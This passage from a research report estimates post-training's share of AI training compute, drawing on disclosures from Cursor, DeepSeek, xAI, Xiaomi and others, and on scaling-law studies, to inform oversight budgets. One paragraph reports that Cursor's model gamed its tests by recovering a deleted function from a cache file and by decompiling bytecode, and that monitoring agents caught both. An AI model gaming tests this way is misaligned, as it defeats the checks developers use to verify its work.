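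However, the 85% covers "additional training", which appears to include continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. Cursor mentioned continued pretraining separately when it announced the model on its forum, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also describes further pretraining on K2.5's weights, following the recipe for Composer 2. Continued pretraining is a form of mid-training, so it counts as pretraining in an oversight estimate.

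Cursor doesn't give the split between the two, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Continued pretraining as a fraction of Cursor's compute | Post-training as a share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 41% | 50% |
| 60% | 34% |

So 85% is an upper limit on post-training's share. Post-training makes up more than half of the total only if continued pretraining took less than about 41% of the compute Cursor used. That seems likely given how heavily Cursor relied on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5, but the caption doesn't establish it.

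Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, describes some of what the compute was used for. The company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Calculating the reward takes little compute, but making the tasks takes agent time.

Cursor also added a form of behavioural feedback. When a rollout contains a mistake, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, the system inserts a short hint at that point and trains the model to match, without the hint, the predictions it makes with the hint. This fits the broad definition of an oversight scheme. Because it targets individual messages, it may add little compute to a rollout that runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

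The model sometimes gamed the cheap tests, a known problem with such tests. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents, but doesn't disclose what the monitoring cost or whether the 85% includes it.

### Why building on another company's base is a special case

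Cursor's figures are the highest on record here, and they are also the least representative of companies that pretrain their own models.

A company that pays for both pretraining and reinforcement learning has to divide one budget between them, so its ratio reflects a judgement about which is worth more. Cursor didn't face that choice because Moonshot had already paid for pretraining and released the weights, which left Cursor free to spend its whole budget on further training. Cursor's ratio therefore compares its own budget with Moonshot's, and is little guide to the best split.

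Cursor's share would have been much lower if it had used the same amount of compute to train a base model several times larger. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens, which implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Cursor's chart counts operations, K2 and K2.5 together make up 15% of the total, so the total is at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Cursor's part is at least 1.7 × 10²⁵.

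The share may soon fall, because Cursor is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the new model received exactly as much of Cursor's own training as Composer 2.5 did, that training's share of the total would fall from 85% to 8.5%. An oversight scheme for that training would take the same number of GPU-hours as before, but they would be a smaller fraction of the total.

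Cursor's own total doesn't include Moonshot's pretraining, but that pretraining matters for the European Commission's test of whether someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. A ratio anywhere near 567% is far above the test's threshold of one-third, although the test uses FLOP and Cursor's unit is unknown.

A second model built by continued pretraining shows how different the contents of post-training can be. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips:

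| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Preparing new token embeddings | 139 |
| Continued pretraining, main phase (974 billion tokens) | 25,147 |
| Continued pretraining, final phase | 4,988 |
| Continued pretraining on long texts | 4,977 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17,205 |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 |
| Converting to 8-bit numbers | 8 |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 17,968 GPU-hours, equal to 51% of the GPU-hours used for continued pretraining and 34% of the developer's own total. That total excludes the original pretraining of the base model, and including it would lower the share a great deal. It also excludes discarded runs, retries, experiments and the compute for translating training data.

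Post-training took 34% of total training compute, but 96% of that post-training was supervised fine-tuning. A grader that doubled the compute used for reinforcement learning would add 763 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of the total. The compute needed to judge rollouts depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer does, which a single figure for post-training may not show.

### Large open models of 2026

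The 2026 reports on the largest open models are useful mainly for estimating pretraining compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of its two models. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 6.6 × 10²⁴ for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

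At 8*N* per rollout token, post-training matches pretraining compute when the reinforcement learning rollouts contain three-quarters as many tokens as the pretraining text. That is about 25 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 15 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra, across all of each model's specialist teachers. R1-Zero's rollouts can't have exceeded 0.35 trillion tokens, even if every one had reached the highest length limit. Matching pretraining in GPU time would take far fewer tokens, because generation is slow.

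Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) lists reinforcement learning across several domains and levels of reasoning effort among the model's main features. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an outside engineer's account, describes nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels. It also reports that training and evaluation created 51 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual machines in which an agent runs its commands.

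That is nearly ten times the number of rollouts in R1-Zero's run. The comparison is loose, since some sandboxes were used for evaluations and others were copies that let a judge inspect finished work without disturbing it. But an agent's rollout is often much longer than the answer to a maths question. The same account reports that a reinforcement-learning experiment with texts of up to a million tokens can run on a few hundred GPUs, so very long rollouts don't necessarily require an enormous cluster.

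DeepSeek has also changed how it judges outputs on tasks without a simple check, dropping the conventional reward model that outputs only a score. In V4's training, the model being trained also judges outputs against a rubric, and DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to its judging too. OpenAI's judge in 2022 was about one twenty-ninth the size of the model it scored, while V4's judge is the same size as the model and reasons before it scores. Judging may therefore account for part of the growth in post-training compute.

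### What the disclosures show together

Post-training has grown at the developers that disclosed more than one figure. DeepSeek's rose from 5,000 GPU-hours for V3 to 100,000 for R1-Zero and probably more than 266,000 for V3.2. xAI reported a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and Cursor reported a twentyfold increase from Composer 1 to 1.5. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the shares, because each developer presumably counted in much the same way each time.

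In all three cases, though, pretraining changed little or not at all while post-training grew, which pushes the share up quickly. A new base model can bring it down again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about three times as many FLOP as V3's, so a 10% ratio of post-training to pretraining compute on V3 would have fallen to about 3.4% if DeepSeek had kept the amount of post-training the same. Someone planning an oversight budget should therefore expect the share to rise and fall between generations, even if post-training never shrinks.

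The disclosures are a poor guide to the typical model because companies choose which numbers to publish, and these numbers helped them make a point. DeepSeek presented V3 as economical, while xAI and Cursor wanted to show that they could scale reinforcement learning. Three of the eight models below come from DeepSeek and two from Cursor. None comes from Google or Anthropic, and OpenAI's only entry is from 2022. The evidence is also weaker for the higher shares. The smallest shares come from itemised accounts, while the claims at or above 50% come from a launch slide, one sentence in an announcement and a chart caption on a product page.

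The series is enough to reject the 2022 assumption that post-training always takes a percent or two of the compute used for pretraining. It also supports the claim that at least one company has used more compute for post-training than was used to pretrain its base model. It isn't enough to estimate an industry average, or to claim that post-training now accounts for half of the compute used to train the leading closed models.

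In the table, the share is also the percentage by which doubling post-training would raise the total bill, in whichever unit the developer used.

| Model | Year | What the developer disclosed | Ratio (*r*) | Share (*s*) | Main omission or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 64.9 against 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% | 1.8% | Leaves out labellers and reward-model training |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 5,000 against 2.783 million GPU-hours | 0.18% | 0.18% | Probably leaves out the reasoning teacher |
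| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 100,000 against 2.664 million GPU-hours | 3.75% | 3.6% | Leaves out the later stages that produced R1 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Parity on a slide | About 100%, read literally | About 50%, read literally | Unit unclear; 17–29% in FLOP if parity means GPU time |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | More than 10% of pretraining cost | Over 10% | Over 9% | May leave out specialists; denominator unclear |
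| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | More than the base model's pretraining | Over 100% | Over 50% | Unit unclear; may be another company's base |
| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | 85% of total compute | Up to 567% | Up to 85% | Includes continued pretraining; another company's base |
| Indic-first model | 2026 | 17,968 against 35,251 GPU-hours | 51% | 34% | Leaves out the base's pretraining; nearly all fine-tuning |

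## Estimating the share when developers do not disclose it

Most developers don't publish how they split compute between pretraining and post-training, so outsiders have to estimate it from other public information. Pretraining compute is usually easy to estimate for an open model, because the technical report gives the active parameters and the token count. Post-training compute is harder to estimate, though an open developer may give a dollar figure or a number of steps. Developers of closed models often give neither, so analysts have to work from prices and company accounts.

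### A worked case: MiMo-V2.6-Pro

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives the cost of reinforcement learning for two open models and enough detail to put a price on their pretraining. Xiaomi doesn't publish the ratio of the two, so the ratio here is an original outside estimate. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger model, it takes four steps:

1. **Pretraining FLOP.** The model has 42 billion active parameters and Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens. The 6*ND* rule gives 6 × 4.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
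2. **GPU-hours.** An H100-class chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At the 15–35% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, the run takes between 6.1 million GPU-hours (at 35%) and 14.2 million (at 15%).
3. **Dollars.** At $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $12 million to $28 million.
4. **Ratio.** Xiaomi put the reinforcement-learning bill at $2.6 million, so *r* is about 9–21% and *s* about 8–18%.

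The same steps give a somewhat lower ratio for the smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Pretraining FLOP | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining cost (estimated) | $12–28 million | $7–16 million |
| Reinforcement-learning cost (stated) | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
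| Ratio (*r*) | 9–21% | 6–13% |
| Share (*s*) | 8–18% | 5–11% |

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Xiaomi pretrained on H100-class chips. It doesn't name the chips.
- The $2.6 million also reflects a price of $2 per GPU-hour. If Xiaomi used some other price for its bill, anywhere in Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00, *r* for the Pro model could be as low as 6% or as high as 29%.
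- Reinforcement learning is nearly all of post-training. The bill leaves out a short stage of supervised fine-tuning beforehand and a round of distillation from several teachers afterwards, so the true ratio is higher by an unknown amount.
- Mid-training is small. Xiaomi doesn't say how many tokens it used. If it was 3 trillion and counts as pretraining, *r* falls to about 8–19%.
- The image and audio encoders don't matter. This one is fairly safe for images at least: the image encoder has 681 million parameters and saw a little over 4 trillion tokens, which adds about 0.2% to the pretraining FLOP.

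The bill also covers only compute, and building the tasks can cost as much again. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a simulated website for training agents at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Two hundred would cost $4 million, more than Xiaomi's whole reinforcement-learning bill. An oversight scheme that needs new tasks or expert-written rubrics will also have costs of this kind, which a compute ratio leaves out.

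### Checking the estimate

The pretraining half of the estimate can be checked by applying the same steps to DeepSeek-V3, whose GPU-hours are public. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.6 million to 6.2 million GPU-hours under the same assumptions. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million, which is at the efficient end of the range and implies utilisation of about 35%. If Xiaomi achieved the same utilisation, pretraining MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost about $12 million and *r* is close to 21%.

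An outsider can compare the bill for the reinforcement-learning half with a token count. Each of Xiaomi's steps trains on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, and its timeline of interruptions covers 30 steps. If that was the whole run, the model trained on 81 to 111 billion rollout tokens. At 8*N* FLOP per token, that is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4–0.5% of pretraining compute, whereas the bill is 9–21% of the cost of pretraining.

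This gap is too large to come only from generating text, which uses chips inefficiently and normally causes a gap in this direction. Xiaomi attributes 43.5% of the bill to the learning step, which is about 570,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. At 6*N* per token, the learning step would have run at only 1.0–1.4% of peak speed, far below what it should reach.

Several things could account for the difference:

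- Attention costs more on long texts. The average rollout has 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and ten of the model's 70 layers look back over the whole text. From the published dimensions, attention might add about 60% to the counted FLOP at that length.
- Chips assigned to learning may have sat idle while they waited for rollouts, and hardware faults interrupted the run several times.
- The bill may cover more than the 30 steps in the timeline. At 1% utilisation overall, $2.6 million would pay for about 43 steps of this size, and at 10% it would pay for about 430.

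Xiaomi's account doesn't give enough detail to tell which of these matters most, so the FLOP ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%, depending on how many steps the bill covers. The money ratio is much less uncertain, because the bill is a stated figure and only the pretraining cost needs estimating. It is also more useful for estimating the cost of oversight.

The cost per rollout depends heavily on the number of steps. Thirty steps would mean about 750,000 rollouts at $3.45 each, and 430 steps would mean about 10.8 million at 24 cents each. Both costs are well above the 4 cents for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rollouts were single answers to maths and coding questions rather than long agent sessions.

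### Epoch AI's estimates

Estimates for closed models rest on much less information. Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% of pretraining compute, but this was a best guess for o1-high, the version that thinks longest. OpenAI had not confirmed that GPT-4o was the base model or said how much compute the extra training took, and it still hasn't published a figure that could be used to check the estimate.

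Another estimate in the same article is easier to test, and it was too high. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as its base model's pretraining. The figure calculated from DeepSeek's GPU-hours is 3.75%.

Calculating an upper bound would have exposed the error. R1-Zero's rollouts contained at most 0.35 trillion tokens. At 10*N* FLOP per token, which includes a pass through the reference copy, that is about 4% of V3's pretraining FLOP. Including attention would raise the bound somewhat, but not to 20%. Anyone who knows the number of steps, the rollouts per step and the length limit can do the same calculation without guessing utilisation.

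The estimate for GPT-5 is more indirect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most earlier language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. It estimates that the reasoning techniques of late 2024 let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with the same performance costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

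The ratio in that example rises from 1% to 10% without any additional post-training compute, because the base model takes less compute to train. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI then scaled up post-training on a smaller base model as far as time and data allowed, which suggests a ratio above 10% for GPT-5.

The available evidence sets only a loose upper limit on post-training's share. Epoch AI also claims that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. If pretraining the smaller base model cost $20 million, post-training could have cost up to $182 million, nine times as much, before the total exceeded GPT-4.5's $202 million. The dollar figures are illustrative, and Epoch AI says that its estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. The argument supports a rise in post-training's share much better than it supports any particular ratio.

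Estimates for other companies' models at about the same time were far lower. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put post-training at around 5% of pretraining compute for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. They thought it was likely under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, and that Google had increased post-training for Gemini 3 but still did less of it than its rivals. They don't explain how they reached these figures, but the figures suggest that an estimate for OpenAI shouldn't be applied to the whole industry.

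### Has post-training grown as fast as Epoch AI expected?

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. It thought reasoning training could soon make up most of the compute used to train frontier models. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pretraining compute and pretraining stays the same, the two would be equal after three to five months at that rate.

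Later disclosures are mixed. xAI's tenfold increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 took about five months, and Cursor's twentyfold increase from Composer 1 to 1.5 took only a few months, so both kept up with the trend. DeepSeek fell far behind it, since V3.2's post-training compute was probably at least 2.7 times R1-Zero's after most of a year, when the trend implied more than a hundredfold increase. DeepSeek gave only a lower limit, so the actual increase may have been larger, but a hundredfold increase would have taken several times as much compute as V3's pretraining.

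In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI concluded that post-training compute probably couldn't keep growing at that pace for much more than a year. It could grow so quickly only because it was a small part of the total. Once it is a large part, tripling it means nearly tripling the whole training budget. The estimate for MiMo-V2.6-Pro fits that view. In late 2026, its developer still had a ratio of only about 9–21%, despite its stated aim of scaling up reinforcement learning.

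So the old growth rate is a poor basis for a forecast. Two more years of tenfold growth every five months would multiply post-training compute by more than 60,000.

### What companies' total compute shows

SemiAnalysis has also estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI divide all their compute among different kinds of work. Lambert showed its chart in a November 2026 talk, citing the news site OfficeChai. In the chart, pretraining falls from 67% of the two companies' combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%.

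The total includes inference, the compute used to run finished models. Pretraining and post-training together fall from 72% of the total at the start to 62% at the end, so the share for everything else rises from 28% to 38%. In the caption, Lambert marks the later quarters as estimates but doesn't say where the estimates begin. The fourth quarter of 2026 wasn't over when he gave the talk, so its figures of 7% and 55% must be at least partly projections.

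The two companies may be doing more pretraining even though its share of compute has fallen. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If their combined compute grew at a similar rate, it increased between 20 and 45 times over the eleven quarters. Pretraining compute would then have grown two- to fivefold even as its share fell by nine-tenths. Post-training compute would have grown 7 to 10 times a year, far below Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold every few months. Compute probably grew faster than spending, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, so the growth figures derived from spending may be too low.

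Anthropic's stock-market filing provides a partial check. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). This roughly matches SemiAnalysis's figure of 62% for training of all kinds. But a split between research and customers can't confirm the shift from pretraining to post-training, which is the part of the series that matters most here.

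What belongs in a company's total is also uncertain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that analysts could reasonably include or exclude that compute, which the model's developer may not be able to redirect to research. The choice affects every share. If post-training uses 55 of 100 units, adding 20 units of inference on partners' clouds lowers its share from 55% to 46%.

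The split may keep changing. In the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) discussed a coming shift from inference to training as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, so the interview isn't independent support for its series.

### Why a company's share says little about a model's share

Most research compute never goes into a released model. This is the main reason the 55% in the series doesn't show that post-training is now more than half of the cost of training a model like Claude or GPT.

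Denain and Wu estimated how much of developers' research compute spending goes to training the models they release. They took spending figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from stock-market filings, and used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. They matched each spending period with models released about a quarter later, and converted those models' training FLOP into dollars with the same formula as in the MiMo estimate.

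| Company | Research compute spending | Part that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

A "final training run" here includes both pretraining and post-training of a released model. The margins of error are wide. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which made up about 40% of its estimated training compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12%.

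If these proportions still hold at Anthropic and OpenAI, and research takes 62% of their compute, final runs take only about 6–14%. Even if all of those runs were post-training, at least three-quarters of SemiAnalysis's 55% would be other work, such as trying out new tasks, testing recipes and training models for internal use. By the same reasoning, most of the 67% for pretraining at the start of the series can't have been final runs either.

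Companies also reuse base models. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model behind GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove OpenAI's progress for 18 months. A company that does this pays for the base model once but for post-training with each release. Post-training therefore makes up a larger share of its quarterly training spending than of any single model's total, which still includes the whole base.

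The table shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Each of three invented companies uses 1,000 units of compute and matches SemiAnalysis's split for late 2026, with 70 units for pretraining, 550 for post-training and 380 for everything else. Each pretrains one base model and releases three models built on it.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 60 | 50 | 10 |
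| Other pretraining work | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Three final post-training runs | 3 × 3 | 3 × 25 | 3 × 20 |
| Other post-training work | 541 | 475 | 490 |
| Everything else | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| **Post-training share of each model** | **5%** | **33%** | **67%** |
| Final runs as a share of research compute | 11% | 20% | 11% |

All three companies fit both SemiAnalysis's series and Denain and Wu's range of 10–23%, yet post-training's share of a single model's training compute ranges from 5% to 67%. An outsider who knows only the company-wide figure can't tell them apart.

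Which share to use for oversight depends on where the developer would apply the scheme. If the scheme doubles post-training compute in the final runs only, it adds 9 units at Company A, 75 at Company B and 60 at Company C, which is 1–8% of each company's compute. If researchers also have to use it in every experiment, perhaps because a recipe tuned without the scheme behaves differently with it, it adds 550 units at each company.

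## Forecasting the share from scaling laws and returns to reinforcement learning

A developer that spends its training budget well shifts money into reinforcement learning until another dollar there improves the model no more than another dollar spent on pretraining. Whether post-training's share will keep rising depends on how close developers are to that point and whether the point is moving. Neither question can be answered from past growth rates, but measurements of how much each stage improves the model per dollar can help.

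Suppose, as a simple model, that a language model's score is *a* log *P* + *b* log *Q*, where *P* is pretraining compute and *Q* is reinforcement-learning compute. Each tenfold increase in either one then adds a fixed number of points. A little more pretraining adds points at a rate proportional to *a*/*P*, and a little more reinforcement learning at a rate proportional to *b*/*Q*. The best split makes these rates equal, so *Q*/*P* = *b*/*a*, whatever the total budget. If a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds a third as many points as a tenfold increase in pretraining, the best split gives reinforcement learning a third as much compute as pretraining, or 25% of the total.

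On this model, the share can rise for two reasons. A developer that starts with too little reinforcement learning will catch up, and the share will stop rising once it reaches the optimum. The share can also rise if better methods or better base models make reinforcement learning more productive, which increases *b* relative to *a*. Much of the increase since 2022 looks like catching up from a very low start.

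### How returns to reinforcement learning level off

The logarithmic model can't hold forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of its problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate, the fraction of answers that are right, after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute. The other terms are:

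- R₀, the pass rate when reinforcement learning starts
- A, the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute
- C_mid, the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain
- B, which sets how steeply the curve climbs

Take an invented run that starts at 21%, with a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Points gained from the last doubling |
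|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.0% | 6.7 |
| 4,000 | 47.7% | 6.7 |
| 8,000 | 53.0% | 5.3 |
| 16,000 | 56.6% | 3.6 |
| 32,000 | 58.6% | 2.1 |
| 64,000 | 59.8% | 1.1 |

Around the midpoint, each doubling adds about the same number of points, as in the logarithmic model. But a developer that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours and extended the line would forecast about 74% at 64,000 GPU-hours, roughly 14 points too high.

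The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of its runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers, for up to 16,000 GPU-hours each. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with the model generating 16 answers to each. They generally left about the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including them made the curves less stable.

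ScaleRL, the best recipe tested, ran for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest of the run. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours was still accurate at 45,000. A developer can therefore find out partway through a run whether the remaining compute is worth buying. Forecasting post-training's share of the industry's training compute is much harder, because it requires extending a curve by a factor of ten or more, and these tests extended one by a factor of only two or three.

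Ceilings also differed between recipes. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, a gain that more compute would not have produced under the old setting. Many other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. A developer with a poor recipe might mistake that recipe's ceiling for the limit of reinforcement learning itself.

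Each curve describes one base model and one set of training problems. A developer that reaches the flat part of the curve can write new tasks, which keeps the additional compute in post-training, or start again from a stronger base. Scout's ceiling was well above the smaller model's. But if the developer has to pretrain the stronger base itself, the added pretraining compute lowers post-training's share of the total.

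### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

Finding the best split requires varying both stages, which would be far too expensive with frontier models. Shen and colleagues did it with small language models that play chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on moves from human games on the website Lichess. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Reinforcement learning used chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

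From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they derived a joint law for the score on a first attempt:

R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts held-out games. C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a reference amount fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. f(L) is the score a base model with loss L reaches after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g is the gain from each further tenfold increase. If f(L) were 50% and g were 8 points, the model would score 42% with 10¹⁹ FLOP and 58% with 10²¹. The law is a straight-line approximation to the rising part of the curve that Khatri, Madaan and their co-authors used.

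Pretraining helps in two ways. A lower loss raises f(L), and the rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. More pretraining tokens also raise g, so the model improves faster. Model size has a smaller effect on g. In the simple model above, *b* grows as pretraining grows, which is a reason for the best share to rise with the budget.

Among the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best ones used 5% of their compute for reinforcement learning at small budgets and 32% at large ones. At small budgets, starting reinforcement learning early left more compute for it, but this couldn't make up for a weak base model.

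Shen and colleagues then used the law to score recipes they hadn't trained. They searched 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters and 260 budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, trying 400 splits for each pair. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did. These shares are equivalent to post-training ratios of 25% and 39%.

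If total compute grows with the square of model size, as it does under the standard "Chinchilla" rule for balancing parameters against tokens, the budget grew about 185-fold between those two models. The best share therefore rose slowly, by about 3.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, four more tenfold increases would bring it to about 42%.

Extrapolating that far is unsafe, though, because MiMo-V2.6-Pro's pretraining alone took about 7,600 times the largest budget in the search. The law also has no ceiling, because most of the runs ended before their curves flattened. The measured slopes shrank on easier puzzles, where strong models were already close to the maximum, and Shen and colleagues describe the link between pretraining tokens and slope as a local trend. If frontier runs reach the flat part of the curve, the law will overstate the best share. Chess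 is also one narrow task with an exact reward and a vocabulary of 81 tokens, whereas frontier developers train on many kinds of task and may run short of good ones. A developer that kept finding valuable new tasks could have reason to choose a share well above the law's figure.

The search looked for the best result per FLOP, but developers pay for chip time. In the simple model, the best ratio is *b*/*a* in whichever unit the developer is trying to save, because a higher price per FLOP leaves *a* and *b* unchanged. A developer minimising cost would therefore aim to spend roughly 20–28% of its training money on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's share of FLOP would be lower, because it uses chips less efficiently.

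#### One attempt or sixteen

These shares are for a model that gets one attempt at each puzzle. When Shen and colleagues also measured how often at least one of sixteen attempts was right, the advantage of reinforcement learning mostly disappeared. The smallest model they tested this way improved, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

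How reinforcement learning changed the models' move probabilities helps to explain the difference. On easy puzzles, it mainly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A model that puts more probability on one answer does better on its first attempt and gains less from further attempts.

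The best share therefore depends on how people will use the model. A chatbot usually gets one attempt at a question, which favours reinforcement learning. A system that writes sixteen programs and keeps whichever one passes the tests benefits more from variety, so its developer has less reason to raise the share.

#### The mathematics test

To test whether the pattern holds for ordinary text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions during pretraining, the first at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on about 25,000 maths problems. As before, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and versions pretrained on more text improved faster.

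This is good evidence that pretraining makes later reinforcement learning more productive outside chess. It doesn't support the 20–28% range, because the test used only one model size and produced no estimate of the best split.

### Toby Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that returns to reinforcement learning are poor. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's accuracy on a maths competition against training compute and inference compute, both on logarithmic scales. Accuracy rises about twice as steeply with inference compute as with reinforcement learning compute. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute (two factors of ten) therefore takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute (four factors of ten).

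A developer pays for reinforcement learning once but pays for inference on every use, so which is cheaper depends on how much the model is used. For a model that answers billions of questions, a large training bill can be worth paying if it makes the answers shorter.

Ord also roughly equated a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, which at the exchange rate above is worth a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Six factors of ten in reinforcement learning therefore match two in pretraining, so *b*/*a* is 2/6, or one-third. In the simple model, the best ratio of post-training to pretraining compute is then 33%, which makes post-training 25% of the total.

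Even on Ord's pessimistic figures, a developer should spend about a quarter of its training budget on reinforcement learning, far more than the one or two percent of 2022. This is within the 20–28% from the chess models, although the agreement may be partly luck, since the chess estimate comes from puzzles and Ord's comes from a chart without numbers on its compute axes. His argument does count against the share continuing to rise, because once a developer reaches the best ratio, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold requires increasing the whole budget roughly tenfold.

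#### Information learned per hour

Ord's second argument concerns how much a model can learn from each hour of training. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, or about 11 bits for a model that already knows how common each token is. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for a whole rollout, which may be many thousands of tokens long. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining.

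A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per rollout on average, and only when the model succeeds half of the time. At a success rate of 25% it supplies 0.81 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. Longer tasks spread this information over more tokens. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's average rollout had at least 110,000 tokens, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token.

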